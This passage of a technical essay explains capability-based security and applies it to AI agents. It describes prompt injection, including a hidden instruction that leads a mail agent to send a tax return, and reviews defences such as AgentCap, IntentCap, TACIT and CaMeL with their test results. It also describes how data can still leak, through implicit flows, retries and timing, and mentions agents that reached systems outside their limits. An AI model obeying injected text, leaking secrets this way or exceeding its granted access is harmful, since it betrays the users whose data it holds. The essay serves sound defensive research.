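3. It calls `cap_enter()`, which it cannot undo.
4. It unpacks the file. If a flaw in its code lets an attacker take control, the attacker can use the two descriptors, but the kernel refuses any request to open a file by its full path or to make a new network connection.

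This turns the `cat` example, where the shell supplies two open files, into a limit that the kernel enforces. A program can make up a descriptor number, but the kernel looks it up in that program's own list, so the program gains no new access.

Capsicum works best when a program can open everything it needs before step 3. If the program later tries to load a font or a configuration file by name, the request fails, so it has to open the file earlier or get it through a helper outside the sandbox. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024), a study of software packages that use Capsicum and four other mechanisms, including Seccomp and Pledge, found that developers had to restructure their code to fit the sandbox. Some also ignored Seccomp's finer controls and used it like the simpler Pledge.

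WebAssembly's system interface, WASI, applies the same approach in a portable runtime. WebAssembly is a format for programs compiled from languages such as C and Rust. Each compiled module has its own memory and can affect the outside world only by calling functions that the runtime supplies. WASI defines a standard set of these functions around capabilities. A tax program compiled this way needs a handle for a folder to read the income records, and the runtime interprets the file's name relative to that folder. If the user supplies only the folder with her records, the program cannot name anything outside it.

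A module also gets the time and random numbers through functions that the runtime supplies, so whoever runs the module can replace those functions with versions that reveal nothing.

Capsicum restricts a whole process and WASI restricts a whole module, so neither separates a program from the libraries linked into it. If the tax program holds descriptor 5 for the income records, a currency library in the same process can use descriptor 5 too.

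This is a serious obstacle to using handles to contain libraries. Joe-E avoids it because code cannot turn the number 5 into an object reference. A developer who uses Capsicum or WASI can get similar protection by moving the library into its own process or module. Each call then has to cross a boundary, which usually takes longer than an ordinary call and may require copying data.

### CHERI and the revocation of pointers

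CHERI puts capabilities into the processor, so a single process can be divided up even if its code is in C. In ordinary C, a pointer is just a memory address, and a program can calculate any address. A CHERI pointer also records which range of memory it covers and what its holder may do there. The processor can make the range smaller but never larger. If a library receives a pointer to a 100-byte buffer, it cannot use that pointer to read the 101st byte.

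Hardware keeps a hidden tag for each place in memory that can hold a pointer. When a program writes ordinary data over a pointer, the processor clears the tag, and it will not use a pointer without a tag. If a library copies the bits of a pointer into a file and reads them back, it therefore gets only a number. This meets the condition about forgery, which Miller and Shapiro had said C++ could not meet.

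The tags also allow CHERI systems to revoke pointers. C programs often keep a pointer to memory after they have finished with it. If the system then reuses that memory for someone's password, the old pointer leads to the password. CHERI systems can prevent this as follows:

1. When the program frees a piece of memory, the allocator puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it.
2. Once enough memory has built up there, the system searches the process's memory and registers for tagged pointers into it.
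3. The system clears the tags on those pointers, which makes them useless.
4. The allocator can now safely reuse the memory.

Redell had considered such searches unreliable, but CHERI's tags let the system find every capability. To catch copies that move during the search, the system can either pause the program or check each pointer the program loads. The search takes processor time and quarantined memory sits idle, so programs that free a lot of memory have the most overhead.

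This kind of revocation cuts off every holder in the process at once. A user who wants to cut off the photo editor but not the backup program still needs a caretaker.

*Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* calls CHERI probably the best-known capability architecture today and describes memory safety as the major use for such systems. Memory safety is valuable in C, but it does not make a C program an object-capability program. If a library can still ask the operating system to open any of the user's files by name, memory safety doesn't stop it from reading her email. Someone also has to remove the global variables that different parts of the program share, or at least control which code can reach them.

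### The cost of passing every reference

Even with a perfect mechanism, programmers still have libraries written to get files, clocks and network connections for themselves. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of MIT lecture notes, observes that anyone who imposes a new policy on existing code probably has to preserve all the interfaces its programmers used and add checks to them. For this reason, Joe-E's designers went through Java's library one method at a time.

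New code has to be given its references. Suppose a tax program calls a function that calls another, and so on for ten levels, and the last function needs the date. With ambient authority, it can read the date from the system. Under object capabilities, a programmer has to pass a clock down to it through the other functions. If she later decides that the last function should also write to a log, she may have to change all ten functions again.

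Mike Hearn's essay *Why not object capability languages?* (2025) describes programs that start with a "god object" that provides access to everything. Programmers could avoid much of the rewriting by passing this object to every function, but then every function would have the whole program's authority. One reader replied that the object only needs to exist while the program starts. The startup code can take the clock and the log from it, create the parts that need them, and then discard the object.

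Programmers already do much of this under the name "dependency injection", mostly because it makes software easier to test. For example, a test can supply a fake clock to check what the program does on the day taxes are due. Mettler and colleagues describe the restructuring that Joe-E needs as dependency injection. Teams that already work this way would have less to change, though the libraries they depend on may not follow the pattern.

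Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori is the best test of using object capabilities throughout a system. Its developers removed ambient authority from the whole system and banned changeable static fields. A program could not read the time unless somebody had given it a clock. The compiler caught many violations before a program ran. The developers believed that the ban on changeable static fields had made Midori more reliable, although they found the improvement hard to quantify.

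They also had trouble passing references. If an object needed 15 capabilities, for example, its creator had to supply a list of all 15. Programmers tended to collect capabilities in "big bags" that grew over time. A bag is a small god object, because any code that receives it for one capability gets the others too. To fix this, the developers grouped related capabilities into separate objects.

A programmer can give a stopwatch a clock when creating it, so that nobody has to supply one each time they start or stop it. But anyone who receives the stopwatch can then use it to measure time, which is a problem if the recipient is a library that should not have a clock.

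Midori shows that skilled programmers can build an operating system this way, but not that they can convert an existing one, because its developers controlled the language, the libraries and the kernel. The system also got little use outside the project. The developers set up a few machines as bait for attackers and knew of no successful break-in, but they did not claim to have proved Midori's security at scale.

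Midori's developers made less progress on deciding which capabilities each application should get. Each application came with a manifest that listed the capabilities it needed, and the system decided whether to supply them. A manifest that lists a clock means little to most users, so the developers thought the system should grant some capabilities automatically and combine others into groups that people could understand. But a group broad enough for users to understand, such as "files and network", may include everything a malicious tax program needs.

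## Restricting what an AI agent can do with its tools

An honest program with too much authority is also dangerous, because an outsider may find a way to direct it. *The Confused Deputy*, Norman Hardy's 1988 essay, describes such an incident, with some inessential details changed, that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, who designed the KeyKOS factory, wrote that the incident convinced him capabilities were necessary.

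### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler, the program that turned users' source code into runnable programs, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in the file `(SYSX)STAT` on which language features people used. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to every file in SYSX so that it could write to this one.

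The billing records were in the same directory, in the file `(SYSX)BILL`. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to SYSX, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but no check worked:

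- Refuse any file in another directory: people had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- Refuse any file in SYSX: that name did not exist when programmers wrote the code for debugging output, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there.
- Refuse `(SYSX)BILL`: SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers might have to change the compiler whenever Tymshare added one.

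Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler use either its own authority or the user's for each file. This would have protected the billing records. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files had access rules. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it a capability for an output file. The compiler would use the first for statistics and the second for debugging output. A user could not direct his output to the billing file, because he would have no capability for it. In Tymshare's actual system, he needed only the file's name, because the compiler supplied the authority to write to it.

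### Tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model produces only text, so the agent needs tools, which are programs that read files, send mail or run commands. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe how the model and the tools work together:

1. The client program, which the user runs, sends the model her request and a description of each tool.
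2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. An ordinary program called the interpreter reads the call and runs the tool.
4. The interpreter adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, and runs the model again.

This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user.

Suppose a user asks her mail agent to answer a message from her plumber. The agent can read all her files and send mail to anyone. The message contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send her latest tax return to a certain address. The model may write a call to the mail tool with that address and the return attached. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if its user had written them. The interpreter runs the call because the agent has permission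 to read the return and to send mail to that address.

The agent is in the same position as the compiler:

| | Tymshare's compiler | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority it holds | write to any file in SYSX | read the user's files, send mail to anyone |
| What the outsider supplies | the name of the billing file | text that names the tax return and an address |
| Why the system allows it | the compiler may write there | the agent may send mail |

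Real agents often have more authority than this one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security company, describes agents that connect to separate servers for files, databases, email and shell commands. The model has access to every server's tools at once, so a hostile email can trigger a shell command.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also compares prompt injection to Hardy's confused deputy problem and advises developers to treat it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

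### Where the parallel breaks

Hardy's remedy works because one part of the compiler's code writes the statistics and another writes the debugging output, so a programmer can tie each part to its own capability. A language model has no such separate parts and chooses every tool call based on its whole context, so the plumber's message can influence any call. If the agent holds one capability for the tax return and another for sending mail, an attacker may be able to get the model to combine them.

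The NCSC contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's view that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way.

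Users also want agents to find the target of an action in the text they read. Someone who asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email expects it to find the account number there. Forbidding the model to use anything it reads would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing most of its work.

A limit on a language model's tools can work if a separate program enforces it, because the limit then applies no matter what the model writes. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models, which is right about fixes that depend on the deputy to keep its authorities apart.

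### Replacing "send mail to anyone"

In the capability approach, the model only proposes calls. A checker outside the model holds the authority, and each subtask gets references only to what it needs. For the plumber's message, the agent's developer can replace the tool `send_mail(to, text, attachments)` with `reply(text)`, which has no argument for an address:

1. The user selects the plumber's message and asks the agent to answer it.
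2. A launcher, which is ordinary code, starts a subtask with a fresh context. It puts two references on the subtask's list, one for reading this message and one for sending a single reply to its sender.
3. The model reads the message and writes `reply("Thursday at ten is fine")`. This is still only text.
4. The checker finds the reply reference on the subtask's list, fills in the plumber's address from its own records, sends the mail and deletes the reference.
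5. If the model instead asks to open the tax return or write to another address, the checker finds no matching reference and refuses.

The checker doesn't have to detect the hostile line or whether the model has followed it. Its handling of the address still needs care, because the sender of an email can specify a separate address for replies.

The hostile line can still do several things:

- It can change the reply. The model might agree to a price that the user never accepted.
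- It can get the model to put anything in the subtask's context into the reply. If the plumber wrote the line himself, the reply goes straight to the attacker, so the launcher must not give this subtask the tax return as well.
- It can make the model repeat requests that the checker refuses, which wastes time and money.
- It can make the model mislead the user, for example by reporting that the plumber has cancelled.
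- It can reach another subtask. If the model's report becomes part of the context of a subtask with more authority, any instruction hidden in the report goes with it.

### Checking where an argument came from

The launcher can fix the recipient of a reply in advance, but in longer tasks the model has to fill in some of the important arguments itself. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses this with a gate that checks where those arguments came from.

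In AgentCap's banking example, the policy writer marks the recipient of a payment as a protected argument, the user's request as trusted, and free-form text from documents as untrusted. During the task, AgentCap records the values that each source supplies. The gate blocks a proposed payment if its recipient appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named that recipient.

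The gate tests six other conditions. For example, the agent must check the balance before it can pay, and it may not hold certain combinations of rights. The model must also supply a purpose from an approved list, though a model under an attacker's influence can supply a false one.

If a call passes every test, the gate issues a signed token. In the banking policy, the token allows one payment within 30 seconds. A second program, the gateway, verifies the token before it forwards the call to the tool.

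AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent after each refused or abnormal call. After three in a row, the score is 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the agent loses all its tokens. An attacker could presumably shut an agent down by planting text that provokes three refusals.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. They ran two OpenAI models with and without AgentCap:

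| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User's task completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Its checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

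Some of the attacks that still succeeded only required the agent to write a misleading answer, which checks on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that the policy hadn't marked as untrusted.

The zeros are encouraging, but each comes from a single run against attacks that nobody had designed to defeat AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves. They fixed the policies before the runs and included no rules for particular attacks. But they worked from the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and user tasks, and a company that deploys an agent rarely has a list of everything its users will ask for.

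*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) extends this idea with a system called IntentCap, which allows only one source to fill each field of a tool call. The four possible sources are the user's request, the instructions for the workflow, the tool's definition, and whatever the agent finds while working.

In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post the result as an issue, or public note, in a named repository on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Text from the PDFs may go into the body of the issue, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. This also prevents the model from accidentally using a table heading as the repository's name.

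A language model drafts a short-lived grant, called a lease, with a value for each field. An ordinary program then checks the draft and accepts the repository name only if it also appears in the user's request. If a hidden line in a PDF misleads the model into naming another repository, the draft therefore fails the check. The lease expires after the agent creates one issue.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94 percent), so separating the sources provided nearly all of the protection in this test.

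These were recorded events, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on a working agent to future work, along with the delay that the checks cause and attackers who target the labelling of sources. The checker does not let a value that the model works out from several sources fill a protected field unless the user has authorized it. If the user pastes a document into her request, the prototype does not let the pasted text fill these fields either.

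### Tools that do more than they claim

A checker can approve a tool call that looks harmless but causes harm because the tool does something its description leaves out. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, give the example of a tool that writes files but also reports each use, and the file's size, to an outside server. A programmer working on secret code might not want even that information to leave her machine.

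Their design aims to give each tool call only the authority its purpose requires, though it doesn't use capability tokens. It combines an analysis of the tool's code with small sandboxes inside the tool:

1. The tool's developer wraps each operation that affects files or the network in a sandbox, which takes its limits from the call.
2. An analyser examines the code and lists every effect it could have. It also checks that no effect bypasses a sandbox and that the code cannot alter the limits.
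3. When the tool's server connects, the user's client program receives this list.
4. Before each call, the client compares the list with the user's policy. It refuses the call or sends it with specific limits, such as "write only inside the workspace folder".

Analysing a tool's code would be too strict on its own. The code of a file-writing tool shows that it writes to a path but not which path the model will choose, so an analyser would have to treat every call as a threat to every file. A sandbox can check the actual path when the call runs.

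The team tried the design on three programming scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one. In one, the agent publishes a project on GitHub. This is fine if a settings file contains only harmless options but not if it contains a secret key. The researchers recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
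|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 | 3 |

Six cases are enough to show how the design works but not how often it would fail. The researchers also supplied the correct policy for each request, so they tested only whether the system could enforce it. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect more mistaken refusals with Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. The prototype controls web access only by domain, so it cannot distinguish reading a post on a social network from writing one. A full version would also need hardware that can prove a remote server is running the code the analyser examined.

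### Agents that add to their own tools

Some agents change what they can request while they work, by loading new instructions, writing their own tools or starting other agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime built on the principle that such changes must not expand what an agent is allowed to affect.

Agent libOS applies this by checking each operation at the point where it reaches a file, a network service or another resource. If an agent writes itself a tool for deleting files, the tool has to pass the same check as any other request to delete a file. An operation goes ahead only if all of the following hold:

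- the agent has a capability for it;
- the operation is within the limits that the operator set for the task;
- a fixed policy or a person has approved it;
- it fits within the agent's budget.

An agent cannot take an action without the capability for it, even if the action is approved. When one agent starts another, it can pass on no more authority than it has. A separate set of labels controls where data may go.

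Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks that included attempts to gain authority by these routes. The system allowed all 119 authorized effects and no unauthorized ones. When a simple program passed calls straight to the tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorized. With a confirmation step added, 20 of 64 were unauthorized. Zhang warns that both comparison setups are deliberately simple and that the scripts test the runtime, not a model's judgement.

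In 12 further runs with a live model, the agent maintained software, did research, analyzed data and worked in a web browser. In the browser task, it had to issue a partial refund and ignore an instruction planted in a customer's page. All 12 runs passed the safety and task-completion tests, but they used only one model configuration and a few tasks that Zhang designed.

Zhang says the system does not prevent prompt injection. Hostile text can still change an agent's plan, use up its budget, or lead it to a harmful action that the task's policy permits. Some tools run as ordinary programs with the user's full authority, so they need a stronger sandbox of their own.

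The people who built each of the four systems also ran its tests. AgentCap's evidence is the most independent, because its tests used attacks that other researchers wrote for AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Tests by outsiders would be valuable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached systems outside their intended limits.

### When the model can see the token

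A capability token may be a string that the model includes in its calls, as in a scheme Semgrep proposes for agents that work together. A server gives the agent a token such as `cap_7f3a9b`, which permits it to read one folder of reports until a set time, and the agent sends the token with each request. If a report contains an instruction to delete all files and the agent tries to follow it, the server refuses, because the token permits only reading.

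But if the identifier is in the model's context, it behaves like a password capability, so anyone who copies the string gets the access. A hostile report could contain an instruction to include the identifier in an email. KeyKOS can keep capabilities out of a message, but a model's context is all text, and a filter that searches outgoing mail for identifiers would miss one the model had spelled backwards. Semgrep's proposal requires the server to refuse a request if the capability has expired, has been revoked or doesn't cover the request, but it doesn't mention refusing a request from the wrong agent.

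AgentCap ties each token to one agent and one session. The gateway checks who is presenting the token, so a copy is useless to anyone else, much like a copied capability in Gong's identity-based system. An agent can pass authority to a helper in the same session, but the helper receives its own token, with the same or tighter limits on time and number of uses. In small tests of this rule, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

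*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on Cloudflare's blog, ties the token to a secret key instead. The program that runs the model holds this key and uses it to prove that each request is genuine. The model never receives the key, so it cannot reveal it. DPoP, an existing standard for such proofs, covers a request's web address and type but not its contents, so the program must make sure that it sends exactly the request it checked.

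Both methods make a stolen token useless outside its intended session, but neither stops hostile text from causing the model to misuse the token within that session. An attacker who can influence the model there doesn't need a copy of the token, just as Ted doesn't need Bob's capability if Bob will act for him.

A developer can also keep the token out of the model's context. The model writes a label such as `reply_1`, and the checker looks it up on the current subtask's list. Programs in the 1966 design used list positions in the same way. If the model publishes the label, no one gains access, because the label means nothing outside that subtask.

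### Who decides what a task needs

One objection is that useful tasks require dangerous authority. An agent that pays bills must be able to move money, and a programming agent must be able to run commands. Narrower tools reduce the danger but don't remove it. For example, Agent libOS replaces the general command for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, with a set of specific operations. The agent can send changes only to destinations already in the project's settings, and it cannot add options that would make Git run other programs. But if the operator also lets the agent run arbitrary programs, the agent can run Git directly with all the user's authority.

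Narrow tools also help less when the user wants the agent to take the target of an action from a document. If she asks it to pay the invoice in an email, the account number appears only in untrusted text, so AgentCap would block the payment unless the policy marked that field as trusted. She could confirm the number herself, but she would then be doing the part of the job where a mistake matters most.

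Somebody also has to write the grants, and Silverlock acknowledges that they may grant too much to avoid complaints. He suggests writing one template for each kind of task, such as a nightly comparison of two ledgers, so that the number of policies doesn't grow with the number of runs. The system would then propose removing unused rights and adding rights that tasks fail without. A person has to review each change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused right may be needed in a rare emergency.

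A model can also write the policy. Progent, an earlier system, does this for each task. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68 percent of tasks when there was no attack, while AgentCap, with its handwritten policies, completed 78 percent. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model had not predicted their arguments. IntentCap also uses a model to draft its grants, but a bad draft is less of a concern because the checker refuses anything beyond what the user authorized.

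People make mistakes in policies too. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service example, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a combination of rights that another rule prohibited. An error like this is fairly easy to find, but a grant that is too broad causes no failures, so it may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

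Many agents avoid these decisions by asking the user to approve each action. Adam and colleagues object that people tire of such requests, and that approval is meaningful only if the user can work out what a command will do. Silverlock expects "reflexive clicking" if a person has to approve every step. These claims are plausible, but neither source gives figures. Semgrep notes that agents can offer a setting that approves everything automatically, so some users don't see the requests at all.

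The usual response to careless approvals is to ask the user less often. If the checker refuses everything outside the task, the user has to approve only the few actions that are both permitted and risky. For highly sensitive data, Zhang's system limits each approval to one exact message and recipient and lets it be used only once. A careless approval then releases only one message, though it may be the one the attacker wanted.

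## Restricting where an AI agent can send the data it reads

Suppose a user lets her mail agent read her income records, which it needs for her tax return, and write to her plumber, which it needs to arrange a visit. A line hidden in one of the plumber's messages leads the model to make two tool calls:

1. It reads the income records. The checker allows this because the agent may read them.
2. It writes to the plumber and mentions her salary. The checker allows this because the agent may write to him.

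The model's context carries the salary from the first call to the second, so limiting either call alone doesn't stop the leak. AgentCap checks where the address came from, but that check passes if the user named the plumber herself. If an outside company hosts the model, the first call has already sent that company her records.

A launcher could keep the records out of any subtask that writes to the plumber. But if the user wants a summary of the records sent to her accountant, one subtask needs both the records and the mail tool. The system then has to control what happens to the data after the agent reads it.

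### How TACIT keeps a secret wrapped

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes short programs in the language Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time. A compiler checks each program before it runs, and the program can reach files, commands and the network only through a library of object capabilities.

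In most languages, a type describes what kind of value something is, such as text or a number. An experimental feature of Scala 3, capture checking, also records which capabilities the value can reach. If `f` is a capability for a file, two functions that take a piece of text `s` have these types:

| Function | Type | What the type records |
|---|---|---|
| `s => s.length` | `String -> Int` | takes text, returns a number, reaches no capability |
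| `s => f.write(s)` | `String ->{f} Unit` | takes text, returns nothing useful, can reach `f` |

A function that has no access to any capability is called pure. It can calculate a result, but it cannot write to a file, send a message or change anything outside itself.

TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's code cannot open. The code can only give the wrapper a function, using an operation called `map`. The wrapper applies the function to the secret and wraps the result. The operation's declaration contains the security rule:

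`def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]`

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that the compiler accepts only a pure function.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of a secret contract and later asks how long the summary is. The compiler accepts the agent's program, which works as follows:

1. The program requests access to a folder and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code.
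2. It reads the contract, which arrives in a wrapper.
3. It passes the wrapped contract to a local model that the user trusts. The summary comes back in a wrapper too.
4. It prints the summary. The user's screen shows the text, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.
5. In the next turn, it runs `summary.map(_.length)`. Counting characters needs no capability, so the function is pure. The user sees the number, and the agent again sees asterisks.

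The compiler rejected this line, which an agent wrote during the tests:

`githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }`

Printing needs a capability for output, so the function's type is `String ->{x$1} Unit`, where `x$1` is the compiler's name for that capability. The `map` operation requires `String -> Unit`, so the compiler reports a mismatch and the program never runs. Writing the key to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason. Requesting a new file or network capability there also fails, because the request itself needs a capability.

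An agent might also try to save the folder capability for later by returning a function that uses it. The compiler rejects this because the type of the block's result cannot refer to a capability that exists only inside the block. Access therefore ends when the block does, and no caretaker is needed to revoke it.

Some Scala features, such as casting a value to a different type, could hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that bans these features, much as Joe-E's verifier bans parts of Java. Unlike Joe-E, TACIT can allow global capabilities. If a function uses the global console, its type includes the console, so the compiler still rejects passing that function to `map`. Programmers therefore don't have to pass every reference down through many levels of functions.

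### TACIT's safety test

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a secret directory that held access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the request itself was malicious, such as a demand for all the keys or a claim to be an administrator who urgently needed them.

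They ran these 131 trials with each of two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as ordinary text. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | Wrapped | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with planted attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
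| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with planted attacks | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, secrets leaked in 13 trials, 10 of them malicious requests. Only three of the 240 planted attacks worked against the unprotected agents, so they barely tested the wrapper. The malicious requests were a much harder test, especially with MiniMax, which leaked secrets in eight of the 11.

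The agents also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Claude's completion rate rose from 83.3 to 99.2 percent, and MiniMax's rose from 88.3 to 90.0 percent. The researchers warn that Claude's score without the wrapper may be an artifact of their setup, because Claude often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack instead of finishing the task.

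### What the types guarantee

The type rule covers every program an agent might submit, including ones that no test covered. If the compiler applies the rule correctly, a function inside `map` cannot send the secret anywhere, even if a hostile model wrote it.

The trials support a weaker claim. There were no leaks in the 262 protected trials, but that result is compatible with a true leak rate of about 1 percent, even if the trials were independent. The trials do show that current models can work under the rule, which a proof about types could not establish.

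The guarantee depends on several things that the user has to trust:

- the Scala compiler and the system that runs the compiled code;
- TACIT's library, about 1,000 lines for the parts that all agents share;
- the local model, which sees the secrets and must not carry them over into later answers.

Odersky and several of his co-authors had already published machine-checked proofs about the underlying type system. They say a further argument would be needed to show that safe mode works as promised.

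The types don't prevent all leaks. A function inside `map` can take longer for one secret than for another, so its running time can serve as a covert channel. External commands run outside Scala's rules, so if the agent may run a program that uploads files, the types don't restrict what it uploads. The types also don't ensure that answers are correct, since a hidden instruction in the contract could still make the local model write a false summary.

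### The cost of writing Scala

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents perform worse when they have to write Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. The researchers attribute the improvement to clearer descriptions of data and the compiler's error messages. At most 8 percent of the programs needed a second attempt.

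On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five problems.

These results measure the overhead of using the language more than the overhead of hiding data from the agents, because the customer-service tools return ordinary records that the agents can read.

### CaMeL's tags

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which also has a model write a program. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but CaMeL's capabilities are closer to labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes them as tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. Holding a tagged value does not give a program the right to use anything.

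CaMeL divides the work between two models:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value they return.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

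A hostile email can therefore change the date but cannot add a step to the program. If only the user and her accountant may read the income records, the same restriction applies to a summary of them, so the policy blocks mailing it to the plumber.

AgentDojo, the benchmark that AgentCap's developers also used, allows a comparison of the two systems. Its workplace-chat tasks are set in Slack. Odersky and colleagues adapted TACIT to it, ran two of the models from CaMeL's evaluation, and set their results beside CaMeL's published ones:

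| Model and system | Banking tasks completed | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks, of 963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |

With o4-mini-high, TACIT trails the other system by more than 20 points on office work and Slack tasks, so Odersky and colleagues are generous to TACIT in calling the two systems comparably useful.

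Only one attack succeeded against TACIT. It planted a recommendation for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counts any mention of hotel B as a success for the attacker. The types did not fail, because TACIT's policy allows public reviews to reach the user.

The AgentDojo results are weaker evidence for the rule about pure functions than the earlier safety test is. In the instructions for this version, the researchers told the model that any side effect inside `map` "also runs immediately". Pure functions have no side effects, so this version may not have required the function passed to `map` to be pure.

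### Criticisms of CaMeL

Odersky and colleagues object that CaMeL confines the agent to a subset of Python without user-defined functions and needs its own interpreter. They also argue that a value loses its tags once it enters a model's conversation, because the conversation is plain text.

The second objection doesn't apply to every labelling system, because a system can label the conversation itself. Everything the model writes afterwards then inherits the label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) does this in a small programming language for agents, and a computer has checked the paper's proof that the language's labels follow the data.

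Garby and colleagues found more serious problems in CaMeL. One is a leak through code that doesn't run, a trick that Fenton described in 1974. Suppose a hostile program is meant to reveal whether an account balance, which is secret, exceeds some threshold. It starts with two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both true:

| Line of the program | If the balance is above the threshold | If it is not |
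|---|---|---|
| `if balance > threshold: tmp = False` | `tmp` becomes false and secret | the assignment doesn't run, so `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | the assignment doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| `if rich: send_email(...)` | the email goes out | no email |

CaMeL raises a variable's tag only when an assignment runs. At the end, `rich` matches the secret but has a public tag, so the policy allows the email.

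The other leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, a Python loop outside the interpreter has the model try again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of the secret, and enough attempts reveal all of it.

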